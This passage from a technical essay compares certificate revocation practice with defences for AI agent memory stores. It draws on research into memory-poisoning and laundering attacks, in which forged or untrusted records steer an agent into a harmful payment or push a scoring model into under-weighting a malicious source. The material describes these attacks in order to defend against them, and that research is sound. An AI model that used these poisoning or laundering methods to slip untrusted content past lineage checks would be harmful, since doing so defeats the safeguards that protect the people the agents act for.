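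The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the text. If it covered only the text, an attacker could get a forged record timestamped in February, steal the key in March and then sign it. The forgery would have a valid signature and a genuine February timestamp.

### The date a revocation takes effect

A revocation in code signing has two dates. The CA publishes it on one date, but it can take effect from an earlier one. If *s* is the time in the trusted timestamp and *r* is the effective date, Windows accepts the signature only if

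start of certificate ≤ s ≤ end of certificate, and s < r

So a CA could announce on 20 March that a certificate is revoked from 1 March, and programs stamped in February would still pass.

Kim and colleagues call this a soft revocation. In a hard revocation, the CA sets *r* to the day it issued the certificate, which invalidates everything the key ever signed. A soft revocation keeps the developer's older programs valid, but it is safe only if *r* is no later than the thief's first forgery. If the company in the running example set *r* to 20 March, the day it discovered the theft, its agents would still accept every forgery from the previous nineteen days.

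Once a key has been revoked, readers should also reject any signature from it that has no timestamp. Otherwise, a thief could avoid the date check by leaving the timestamp out.

### Late revocation dates in Windows code signing

Kim and colleagues collected 145,582 code-signing certificates from nearly a million signed files. CAs had revoked 5,410 of them, 82.8% by soft revocation. In 132 cases, the effective date was after the certificate expired, so the revocation invalidated none of the properly timestamped files.

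The researchers then looked for malicious programs that had survived a revocation. They started with data on programs seen on the computers of 10.9 million customers of Symantec, a security company. They looked up each program on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, to learn when it was signed and whether it was malicious. They found 1,022 revoked certificates, of which 891 had a soft revocation.

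For 45 of those 891 certificates (5.1%), the effective date was set too late, between one and 1,019 days after the earliest malicious file was signed. Kim and colleagues found 4,716 malicious files signed with these 45 certificates, and 250 of them still passed as valid.

The true number is probably higher, because VirusTotal had signing details for only 38% of the programs. The CA can also only work from the files it knows about, so a date that looks right can turn out to be wrong when someone finds an older malicious file.

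Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, repeated the check with newer and larger data. They found 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. CAs had used hard revocation, which cannot be too late, for 941 of them. For the other 413, CAs had to pick a date, and they picked one that was too late for 322 certificates (78% of the 413, or 23.8% of the total). That left 2,792 malicious files valid. The 5.1% in the older study isn't comparable, because it includes certificates for which the researchers knew of no malware.

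These results support hard revocation, which Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) had already proposed for Windows. It does little harm when a criminal set up a fake company to get the certificate, because there are no legitimate programs to invalidate. After a theft it does much more, because it also invalidates programs signed by the rightful owner. Zhao and colleagues found that the owners of 77.8% of stolen certificates kept using them to sign harmless software after the theft, presumably because they hadn't noticed it. The research agent also kept using its stolen key, signing 2,000 genuine records between 1 and 20 March.

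### Nikon's cameras

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. Each camera imports its own certificate. According to *New Setup Menu Item*, a page in the camera's manual, an outside vendor issues these certificates.

The photographer Adam Horshack found a way around the system within days. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera can merge two exposures, the first of which can be a file already on the memory card. Horshack inserted a card with a picture from an uncertified camera, then took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The certified camera merged the picture with the black frame and signed the result. Horshack later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

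Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. About two weeks later it emailed its users a notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, invalidating every certificate loaded into a camera between the launch and the suspension. Nikon wrote that the credentials on images already signed "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", so even photographers who had never used the merging mode lost their proof.

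Many of the images still passed verification. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not look up revocations by default. When Horshack made them do so, the forged images failed. Cameras could also keep signing new pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reports that the service was still disabled on 25 August 2026.

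A soft revocation would not have helped Nikon. Nobody had stolen a key, and the flaw was there from the first day, so no date separated sound images from suspect ones. Timestamps help when a key was safe at first and stolen later. Canon includes them in the image-authentication system it began offering to news organisations in May 2026 (Canon, 2026).

A flaw like Nikon's requires some other way of dividing a memory's records. Suppose the research agent's PDF reader had let attackers insert text since the day the company installed it. If each record's signed source field named the tool that supplied the text, the company could withhold only the records that came through the PDF reader. The company could rely on the field because the key was never stolen.

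### The research agent's 30,000 records

With a trusted timestamp on every record, the company can sort the store in one pass. It sets the effective date to 1 March and keeps the 28,000 records stamped before then in use. Agents stop receiving the 2,000 later ones, along with any forgeries, until someone has reviewed them. If the thief kept to the agent's usual pace of 105 records a day, there would be about 2,000 forgeries, making up half of the records under review.

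Without timestamps, the thief could have given the forgeries any date since the company issued the key, so all 30,000 genuine records are in doubt. With the same 2,000 forgeries mixed in, one record in sixteen would be false. At its usual pace, the research agent would need 19 days to redo the work behind 2,000 records and over nine months for 30,000.

The company may already have evidence that would serve as a timestamp:

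| Evidence | What it shows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The store's own note of when each record arrived | The record existed by that time | The thief can also alter the store |
| A backup made on 28 February | Every record in it existed by then | The thief can alter backups |
| A daily timestamp from an outside authority | Every record on that day's list existed by the end of the day | The thief has the authority's key |

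The store's arrival time is easy to record, and it is enough to sort the records if the thief has only the agent's key. It also exposes backdating, because a record dated 10 February that arrives on 15 March is suspicious. An agent that has been offline will also deliver records late, so the store should hold late records for checking instead of rejecting them.

An outside timestamping authority protects the company even if the thief also controls the store. To avoid stamping a million records individually, the company can hash a list of the day's signed records each night and have the authority stamp that one hash, which takes 365 timestamps a year. Nightly stamps are less precise. If the thief copied the key at ten in the morning, that night's stamp cannot separate the records written before ten from those written after, so the company has to review about 105 more records.

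### When nobody knows the date of the theft

In the example so far, the company knows that the thief copied the key on 1 March. But investigators may establish only that the key was safe on some earlier date, such as the day someone last inspected the agent's computer. Even with perfect timestamps, each extra day of uncertainty puts about 105 more genuine records in doubt.

| Earliest date the thief could have had the key | Genuine records kept | Genuine records to review |
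|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 28,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 February | about 25,050 | about 4,950 |
| 1 December | about 18,500 | about 11,500 |
| Unknown | 0 | 30,000 |

How far back the company should go depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose rechecking a genuine record costs $1, and a forged record that stays in use costs $5,000 on average. Moving the effective date back by one day then costs about $105. If a thief who had the key that day would have signed one forgery, the move is worthwhile when

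p × $5,000 > $105

where *p* is the probability that the thief already had the key. The threshold is 2.1%, so the company should keep moving the date back until it is about 98% sure that the key was still safe.

The answer changes if the good records are hard to replace. At $50 a record, replacing each day's good records would cost $5,250, more than the one forgery could. The company might then accept some risk and keep the older records for everything except payments. It can choose an earlier date for payments than for internal summaries, whereas a CA has to choose one date for every Windows user.

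### ApertoMemory and MemLineage

Ferro's ApertoMemory format in effect uses hard revocation, because it checks every record against the current keyring. Once the company removes the research agent's key, agents by default no longer receive any of the 30,000 records or the forgeries. This is a good emergency response because it is immediate and reversible, since restoring the key restores the records' status.

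However, the format has no standard way to keep the 28,000 older records. Its creation times come from the signer, and it leaves the details of storing information about superseded keys to a later version. The owner of a store can re-sign a record with a note naming its proven author, but the re-signed record is also unverified if that author's key is no longer in the keyring.

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage excludes the theft of a registered key from its threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to withstand. A thief with the research agent's key could therefore write records that pass MemLineage's signature check. The thief could also claim that a forged record was not based on any earlier ones, and MemLineage treats a record without strongly linked sources as trusted. The system has a procedure for replacing a key, but Ouyang and Hou do not describe how to sort the records signed with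 the old one.

MemLineage still contains most of what the company would need. It adds every record's signature to an append-only log and regularly computes a checkpoint, a short value that commits to everything logged so far. A forgery the thief signed on 15 March would appear late in the log, whatever date it contained. If someone outside the company had saved the checkpoint from 28 February, the company could prove which records were in the log by that date.

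The table compares the company's options, assuming that the thief really did copy the key on 1 March.

| Response | Genuine records still in use | Forgeries still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key in the keyring | 30,000 | All |
| Remove the key, as in ApertoMemory | 0 | None |
| Set 1 March as the effective date and trust the signer's dates | 28,000 | All that the thief backdated |
| Set 1 March as the effective date and require outside proof of time | 28,000 | None |

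The company can combine the second and fourth options. On 20 March it removes the key, which stops the forgeries from doing more damage. Over the next few days it checks the timestamps and puts the older records back into use. This requires the agents' software to accept a key together with a cut-off date, which a plain keyring does not allow.

### Reviewing the doubtful records

The quickest way to find the forgeries is to compare the store with a separate list of everything the research agent signed. Kim and colleagues similarly propose that software developers publicly log the hash of each program they sign. Any record that has a valid signature but is missing from the agent's list is a forgery, and the theft happened no later than the arrival of the earliest one. The signing service should keep the list so that someone who copies the key cannot edit it. The list does not help if the thief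 stole the agent's login and had the service sign the forgeries, because it would then include them.

Without such a list, reviewers have to compare the records with their sources, starting with those that agents have already used for payments. They won't catch everything. Kim and colleagues faced the same difficulty in counting the certificates used to sign malware, and borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one search finds n₁ items, a second finds n₂ and both find *b* of the same ones, the estimated total is

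N = n₁ n₂ / b

On average, this estimate was 2.74 times the number of certificates that Symantec and VirusTotal had observed between them.

The company could use the same formula. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 forgeries and another, working separately, finds 40, including 24 that the first also found. Together they have found 76, and the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, so about 24 remain unfound. If both reviewers tend to notice the same clumsy forgeries, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The company should therefore treat 24 unfound forgeries as a minimum.

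When a record passes the review, the reviewer should sign a new version that states who checked it and when. The old signature can stay attached as history, but readers should no longer rely on it.

### Revoking a key after its issuer has expired

Because old signatures remain in use, a CA may need to revoke a code-signing certificate long after it has expired, and must then keep the revocation on its list indefinitely. Kim and colleagues found 278 certificates that CAs had added to their revocation lists and later removed. One CA explained that it had been removing certificates from its list once they expired, as CAs do with website certificates, and it changed its system after hearing from the researchers.

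Zhao and colleagues found a problem that is harder to fix. Windows expects the certificate that issued a developer's certificate to sign the revocation list too, but once the issuing certificate expires, the CA may no longer be able to sign a new list. One large CA confirmed that it could not revoke an abused certificate for this reason. Its policy follows a European standard under which CAs destroy the private keys of expired issuing certificates. Of 9,725 unrevoked abused certificates, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for this problem. Malware signed and timestamped with them can stay valid indefinitely.

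The company could have the same problem with the internal service that issues its agents' keys. Suppose it replaces the service's own key in 2028 and destroys the old one, then learns in 2030 that a thief copied an agent's key in 2027. If the agents' software accepts only revocations signed with the service key that issued the agent's key, nobody can revoke the stolen key. The company should sign revocations with a separate key and, before retiring that key, use it to sign its replacement.

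## Withdrawing what was derived from a bad record

When the company revokes record A, the forged account number survives in record B, the bookkeeping agent's summary. The company also has to withdraw B and anything agents wrote from it. Browser makers face a similar task when someone steals a CA's key, except that revoking the CA also withdraws all the legitimate certificates it issued.

### CAs too large to revoke

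Revoking a CA's certificate cuts off every website below it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) cites a measurement from March 2013, when a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates. If a thief had copied that key, browser makers could have either kept trusting it or made a quarter of the secure web unreachable. Attackers did break into two other CAs, DigiNotar and Comodo. Most software makers removed DigiNotar, which then went bankrupt, but kept the affected certificate of Comodo, which had about a third of the market by 2015.

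PKISN would limit the damage with a public log that records when each certificate arrived:

1. A browser accepts only certificates that are in the log.
2. After a theft, the CA searches the log for the earliest certificate that it did not issue itself.
3. The CA revokes its own certificate from that time on. It signs the revocation with a separate key, which it keeps offline and can use only once.
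4. The browser goes on accepting certificates that entered the log before that time.

If *r* is the time from which the revocation applies, a website's certificate passes only if

CA's arrival in the log ≤ website's arrival in the log < the earlier of *r* and the CA's expiry

This resembles the Windows rule for signed programs, with the log as the source of trusted time. A thief might also use the stolen key to revoke valid certificates, but browsers would ignore any revocation that the key signed after *r*.

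Suppose a CA with 26% of the web's certificates issues them at a steady rate, each valid for 200 days, and discovers a theft after 19 days. Ordinary revocation would disable all the CA's certificates. PKISN would disable only those issued in the last 19 days, which are 9.5% of the CA's certificates and about 2.5% of the web's. The CA could no longer revoke the older certificates itself, so Szalachowski and colleagues advise the owners of those certificates to replace them within days or weeks.

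A cut-off date would help with the research agent's stolen key, because certificates that a CA issued before a theft are still sound. It would not help with record A, because every record that draws on A was written after it.

### Links from a summary to its sources

A certificate names its issuer and is invalid without the issuer's signature, so a browser can always find out what the certificate depends on. Record B has the bookkeeping agent's signature, which stays valid whatever happens to A. Unless the software saved a link to A when the agent wrote B, nobody can tell from B where the account number came from. A summary may also draw on dozens of records, some of which supplied a key fact and others nothing.

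Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage stores these links, called lineage, in each signed record. When an agent writes a record, MemLineage treats whatever the agent last retrieved as possible parents. It gives each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new text. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. Another uses a second language model to score each parent. A third reads the weights from the agent's own model, but Ouyang and Hou have not yet reported results for it.

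Each record also has a trust label. The label is 0 for trusted text such as a user's own instructions, 1 for records derived from trusted text, 2 for records derived from untrusted text, and 3 for outside content such as a web page. A new record *c* takes the worst label among the parents *p* whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Suppose B draws on A, which has label 3 and weight 0.8, and on a trusted contract, which has label 0 and weight 0.6. If τ is 0.3, both parents count and B gets label 3.

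Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of links runs from a record with label 2 or 3 to a later record, and every weight on it exceeds τ, the later record also has label 2 or 3. The proof goes one link at a time, since each record's label is at least as bad as that of any parent linked to it by a weight above τ. The theorem no longer applies to a chain if the software misses one of its links or scores one too low.

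Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a program outside the model checks the labels. It refuses the payment if the account number came from an untrusted record, but agents can still read that record to answer questions. If a trusted bill contains the right account number, the program can use that number instead and allow the payment.

### Three attacks, three defences

Ouyang and Hou tested no defence, signatures alone and MemLineage against three scripted attacks.

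| Attack | No defence | Signatures alone | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants records | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| The attacker gets the agent to store false experiences under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| The agent summarises an untrusted document, then acts on the summary later | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |

Signatures stopped only the attack in which the writer had no registered key. The attack on records A and B is of the last kind. The tests used no language model, and MemLineage gave every parent a weight of 1, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

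The results of a small test with real models were consistent with those of the scripted one. An agent using GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent took it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage. With GPT-5.2, it never took the action, with or without a defence.

### Following the weights for five steps

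Weights of 1 keep the bad label alive however long the chain gets, but they also condemn records that a bad parent barely influenced. A second model's scores are more selective, and Ouyang and Hou examined what happens if those scores fall as text passes through more summaries. They assumed a score of 0.9 for the first link and 30% less for each later one, so that link *k* has weight

0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1)

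| Link | Weight | Label persists if τ = 0.30 | Label persists if τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | Yes |

The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216. Someone who tested only one link might choose a threshold of 0.30, and the fifth summary would then lose the warning. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five. Any threshold below 0.216 would work under their formula, but they tested no value between 0.10 and 0.30.

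Even 0.10 fails at the eighth link, where the weight is 0.074. Agents that summarise one another's summaries for years could easily produce a chain that long. The researchers scripted these scores, so real ones may fall at a different rate or not at all.

### Records with no strong parent

When no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the record 0, or trusted, so the fifth summary in the example above would go straight from label 3 to label 0. This default fails open, and an attacker can try to exploit it, as with soft-fail in a browser. Someone who hides instructions in a web page might cause the scoring model to give every parent a low score. An agent might also write a summary with no recorded parent. In one of Ouyang and Hou's own tests, an untrusted parent's weight of 0.20 was below the threshold of 0.30, and the harmful action went ahead.

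Ouyang and Hou reply that the rule should not assume an untrusted ancestor without evidence. To make the scoring model harder to manipulate, they quote each candidate parent in its input and tell it to treat the text as data. They accept that some risk remains. A company can label such records untrusted instead, or compare several scoring methods.

They also tested stricter settings, which closed all three gaps. One setting refused sensitive actions based on records without parents. It blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which a user had saved a direct instruction to send an email. The user would have to confirm that instruction again.

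Louck found a bigger drawback to the strict default. On three models, labelling doubtful records untrusted cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose sources were unclear. Attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text still succeeded 74% of the time, because the link to the tool was genuine and strong.

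### TMA-NM's guarantee

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, builds on the origin labels described earlier, which a monitor sets when text arrives. Its central requirement is that rewording a record cannot improve its standing. Untrusted text stays untrusted even if a trusted tool repeats it or several untrusted records agree.

TMA-NM guarantees that untrusted text cannot determine the important value in a consequential action, such as the account number in a payment, unless one of two things happens:

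- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
- The user approves that exact action, with an approval that works only once.

In the running example, the account number in B would still be untrusted. The payment agent could use it only if, say, the company's supplier register and the supplier's bank both confirmed it. That requirement would have stopped the payment before anyone knew that A was false.

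Louck had a program check every state of a small model with three records and up to two sessions, and the guarantee held in all 3,270. Louck argues by hand that it extends to stores of any size. In tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% with lineage and never with TMA-NM. The 47% figure depends on Louck's assumption that summarising breaks the link to the source. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep that link as long as the agent had retrieved the source before writing.

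The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels origins correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. TMA-NM also leaves B in the store, where the forged number can still end up in a report. And if a trusted source turns out to have been wrong, the origin label gives no reason to withdraw what agents derived from it.

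### Revocation counters on records A and B

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to withdraw records derived from a bad one without searching for every copy. Each record has a revocation counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the record's owner revokes or corrects it. When a derived record is written, it stores the current counters of all its direct and indirect sources. When an agent later retrieves the derived record, the software compares the stored counters with the current ones.

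| Event | Current counter for A | Counter for A stored in B | Does B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeping agent writes B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The company revokes A | 1 | 0 | No |
| The company restores an old checkpoint | 1 | 0 | No |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. Restoring one brings back the old B but not the old counters, because ClawMMU keeps the current counters elsewhere. The company likewise keeps its revocation list separate from the store.

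Once B fails the check, ClawMMU discards B's old label and treats B as new content entering the agent's context. It also blocks any payment whose account number traces to a revoked source. The payment would have needed the owner's approval even before the revocation, because ClawMMU gives derived records the lowest authority among their inputs and counts the model as a lowest-authority input.

The space needed for counters grows with the number of records a document draws on. At 16 bytes per identifier and 4 per counter, a summary of 50 records needs 1 kB. An annual report that draws indirectly on 20,000 records would need 400 kB, perhaps more than the report itself.

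ClawMMU is a design that nobody has implemented yet. Hu and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks it stops, how long the checks take and how often the owner has to approve something. Like MemLineage, ClawMMU depends on having a complete list of sources.

### MemTX's repairs

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. As soon as someone revokes a record, the software follows the stored links to find everything derived from it, then treats each item according to its type.

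| Type of item | What MemTX does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it | A separate record of the supplier's account number, copied from A |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the system can rebuild it from the remaining sources | Record B |
| Reversible action | Logs that someone has to compensate for it | A payment scheduled for tomorrow |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as "leaked" | A completed payment |

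This approach gives the company a list of affected records. The company can add B's identifier to its published revocation list, so a partner who imported B learns of the problem even without access to any counters.

MemTX also tries to stop bad records earlier. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it until it has passed checks on its evidence, dates, sources and any conflict with existing records. While a record is tentative, the system blocks irreversible actions.

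Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of the software, in small configurations of four records and three concurrent transactions, and found no revocation that missed a linked descendant. Earlier checking had exposed a bug that caused revocations to miss some descendants, and they fixed it.

They then compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 test cases and five models. Sixty cases contained a trap, and the other thirty checked that legitimate work could proceed. MemTX completed 76% to 96% of the cases, depending on the model, and came first on four of the five models. On GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, a rival system with revocation added scored 78% against MemTX's 76%. In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, only MemTX avoided harmful refunds on every model. With GPT-5.5, the same rival made harmful refunds in 25% of the tasks.

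The researchers wrote the cases themselves and reimplemented most of the rival systems. Removing MemTX's search for descendants lowered success by about eleven percentage points. Treating all descendants alike, rather than according to their type, changed the result by at most one case, so finding the descendants mattered much more than how MemTX repaired them.

### Copies without a declared source

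Li and colleagues also made 56 harder cases. Every method failed on every model in one group of these, where an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a copy if the agent declares the text's source, but GPT-5.5 did not declare the source, so MemTX had no link to follow.

The software should therefore record the sources without relying on the agent. It assembles the agent's prompt, so it can list every record the prompt contains. MemLineage automatically lists the records from the last retrieval before each write, but this could miss a record that the agent retrieved earlier and still has in its context. The list should cover everything in the context window at the time of writing.

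Even a complete list of what an agent read only approximates what it used. *MemShift* (2026) makes this point about cases where people withdraw consent for the use of their data and the system needs to find every item that depends on that data.

### The price of marking too much

If the software treats everything in the context window as a source, bad labels spread quickly. Suppose 5% of the company's records are untrusted and an agent reads ten random records before writing a new one. The chance that at least one of the ten is untrusted is

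1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If another agent then writes a summary from ten of these new summaries, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Real retrieval isn't random, but a rule this broad could soon label almost every summary untrusted, and the label would no longer help anyone choose between them.

Most of those summaries would be sound. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions based on those facts. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. With one of the two models they tested, a conclusion depended on a corrected fact in 2,630 cases, and the stored answer was wrong in only 682 of them (26%).

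A conclusion can still hold after a record behind it is withdrawn, if the remaining records are enough to support it. Suppose an agent rates a supplier as reliable if the supplier has either a good credit score or a history of punctual deliveries, and this supplier has both. If the credit score turns out to be false, the rating still holds because the delivery history is sufficient.

Chae and colleagues therefore asked a language model to link each conclusion only to the records that materially supported it. In the longest chains, these links led to about half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones. In live runs, the selective links reduced the number of conclusions the system had to redo by 44% to 57%, with nearly the same accuracy as full links.

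The method works if the conclusion follows from the recorded sources alone. When a source changes, the agent must also go back to all the original inputs, including those without a recorded link. Chae and colleagues found little to save in chains of lookups, where every step was necessary. The account number in record B is a similar case, since A was its only source.

The simulated errors were also honest mistakes, but an attacker who writes the source text can try to hide its influence from the model that chooses the links. The company should therefore use the full list of sources to decide whether a payment may go ahead, and the selective links to decide which summaries to rework first.

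It can also limit the damage by checking individual values instead of whole contexts. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together. A rule that refused any action with untrusted text in its context allowed none of them. Checking where each value came from allowed nine and still blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases.

*PACMI* (2026) uses intermediate labels instead of just keeping or deleting records. When newer evidence replaces a record, any conclusion it supported becomes "needs verification", and any decision that used that conclusion becomes "historical only". Records with similar wording but no link stay active, so the genuine notes about the same supplier would remain available while someone checked B.

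### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

Agents should not use the doubtful records until they have been checked. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every descendant of a bad record at once, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. A rebuilt record returns to use only after it passes validation and any affected records it depends on have also been rebuilt.

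The researchers first tested six existing memory systems, none of which withdraws descendants. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, 92.4% to 99.7% of the actions they examined still used outdated information. Withdrawing all the descendants cut the share to zero, but the researchers assumed that the list of links was complete, which guarantees this result.

Rebuilding restored much less than withdrawal removed. When a source was corrected, trying every possible repair restored 49% of the repairable items in one set of tests and 36% in another. When a source was deleted, the figures fell to 25% and 5.5%, because many items could not exist without it.

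*MEMOREPAIR* saves work by choosing which items to rebuild. Each item *i* has a value *wᵢ* and a repair cost *cᵢ*, and the system selects the set that maximises

Σ (*wᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*)

where a larger λ gives more importance to cost. It can select an item only if it also selects the affected items needed to rebuild it. This recovered 91% to 94% of what exhaustive repair did, for 57% to 76% of the cost. The company could give a high value to summaries that agents use for payments and leave old meeting notes for later.

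*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, still describes the evidence on repairing descendants as sparse. It points out that a single success is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas a test of recovery has to cover every relevant place where the bad content could become active again. After withdrawing B, the company should let its agents keep working for a while, then search again for the forged number.

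### Payments made before the revocation

Revoking A does not bring the money back. Revoking a certificate likewise does not recover a password that someone typed into an impostor's site the day before. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem for ClawMMU.

MemTX does find these actions, because it links each one to the records behind it. But it only logs the "compensation", and someone still has to carry it out. MemTX also classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, although a bank transfer may be reversible for only a few hours. The company should therefore contact its bank before it starts on the summaries.

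Blocking an action in time can be difficult too. In a scripted run of the harder cases, MemTX failed six of 56, and in four of those a false tool result led to an irreversible action before the system had checked the record. Its strictest setting requires at least one fully checked record before such an action, but that record can be unrelated to the payment. The company would do better to check the record that supplied the account number and hold the first payment to any new account for a day or two.

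The payment also leaves records, such as "Invoice 311 paid", that are derived from A and B. The company did send the money, and if it deletes this record along with B, it loses evidence it may need to recover that money. The record should stay available as history, with a note that the payment went to the wrong account, so that no agent treats the supplier as paid.

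## Retiring old formats

A company that starts signing memory records and storing their lineage will already have records with no signature, or with one in a weaker format. Better rules for new records don't make these old ones safer. CAs and software makers have had the same problem with old certificates, which often stayed dangerous for years after the rules improved.

### SHA-1 certificates

SHA-1 is an older and weaker hash function than SHA-256. With enough computing power, an attacker can create a collision, which is two texts with the same SHA-1 hash. Because a CA signs a certificate's hash, the attacker could request a harmless certificate and copy the CA's signature onto a second one for someone else's website. The second certificate could have an expiry date decades away. CAs therefore had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, and browsers had to stop accepting them.

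The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and Firefox began rejecting new ones that day. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) explains that some users immediately lost access to every secure website because their antivirus software or company security scanner replaced each site's certificate with a new SHA-1 one. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla then turned SHA-1 support back on while it worked out how many people the change affected.

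Payment terminals were harder to fix. Markham (2016), in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, reported that the payment processor Worldpay needed nine new SHA-1 certificates within days to keep more than 10,000 terminals working. The terminals could not use SHA-256, and Worldpay had forgotten to renew some certificates before the ban. Dean Coclin of Symantec, Worldpay's CA, later explained in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure* (2016) that many of the terminals across the industry still waiting for replacement belonged to small shops and charities that seldom used them.

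Mozilla agreed, provided that the certificates lasted at most 90 days, appeared in a public log and counted as revoked in Firefox, which never connected to those servers anyway. Andrew Ayer objected that companies would stop taking deadlines seriously, and that revoking the nine certificates would not stop a forged one with the same hash. Richard Barnes of Mozilla replied that an attacker has to prepare the certificate request to create a collision, and that everyone knew who was applying in this case.

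Barnes had a good answer on the nine certificates, but Ayer was right about the precedent. That autumn another processor, First Data, asked for SHA-1 certificates that would last until March 2017. Mozilla insisted that they expire by 31 December 2016. Coclin (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, then asked that First Data be treated the same as TSYS, a smaller processor whose certificates could run until 9 February.

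Before its second attempt to remove SHA-1, Mozilla measured who still depended on it. *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (Mozilla, 2016) reports that SHA-1's share of web use fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* gives a later figure of 0.09% of connections. It also describes a December test that found no security devices using SHA-1 certificates from public CAs in about 2.8 million successful connections. Mozilla then turned SHA-1 off for a growing share of users, and for everyone on 24 February 2017, the day after researchers announced the first practical collision (Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017)).

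Even then, Firefox still accepted SHA-1 certificates from private CAs that users had added themselves. CAs did not vote to end the last permitted uses of SHA-1, in certificates and revocation lists, until January 2026, more than eleven years after the first ballot (Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*).

### Domains that change hands

A sound certificate can also become dangerous when its domain changes hands, because the former owner still has the private key.

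Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, compared five billion certificates with registration records for .com and .net domains. They counted a certificate as stale if

start of certificate < new registration < end of certificate

Data up to July 2021 contained 7.7 million stale certificates for 3.6 million domains, with about 1,200 domains newly affected each day. The median certificate stayed valid for 90 days after the change. The problem does not show up directly in public logs, because the CA issued each certificate properly.

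The true number is probably higher, since a domain that one owner sells directly to another keeps its original registration date. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had misused the certificates. However, in a random sample of 100,000 affected domains, about 1% had links to malware or malicious web pages while a former owner controlled a certificate. An attacker could also create this situation deliberately by buying a domain, getting a long-lasting certificate and returning the domain for a refund.

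Something similar happens when a website leaves a hosting company that holds its private key. In three months of 2022, Ma and colleagues found 695,000 domains that had left Cloudflare, a large hosting network, while Cloudflare still held valid certificates for them. The company in the running example would have this problem if an outside vendor ran one of its agents and held the agent's signing key. When the contract ended, the company would have to stop accepting new signatures made with that key.

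Nobody has solved this problem on the web, but shorter certificate lifetimes are reducing it. Ma and colleagues estimated that a 215-day limit would remove 36% of the days of exposure after a change of owner, and that a 45-day limit would remove 97%. The current maximum is close to 215 days, and the one planned for 2029 is close to 45.

### Windows drivers and the July 2015 exception

Windows controls hardware through programs called drivers, which run in the kernel, the part of the system with access to everything else. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring driver makers to submit new drivers to it for signing. To keep older hardware working, Windows still accepted drivers signed with certificates that certain outside CAs had issued before 29 July 2015.

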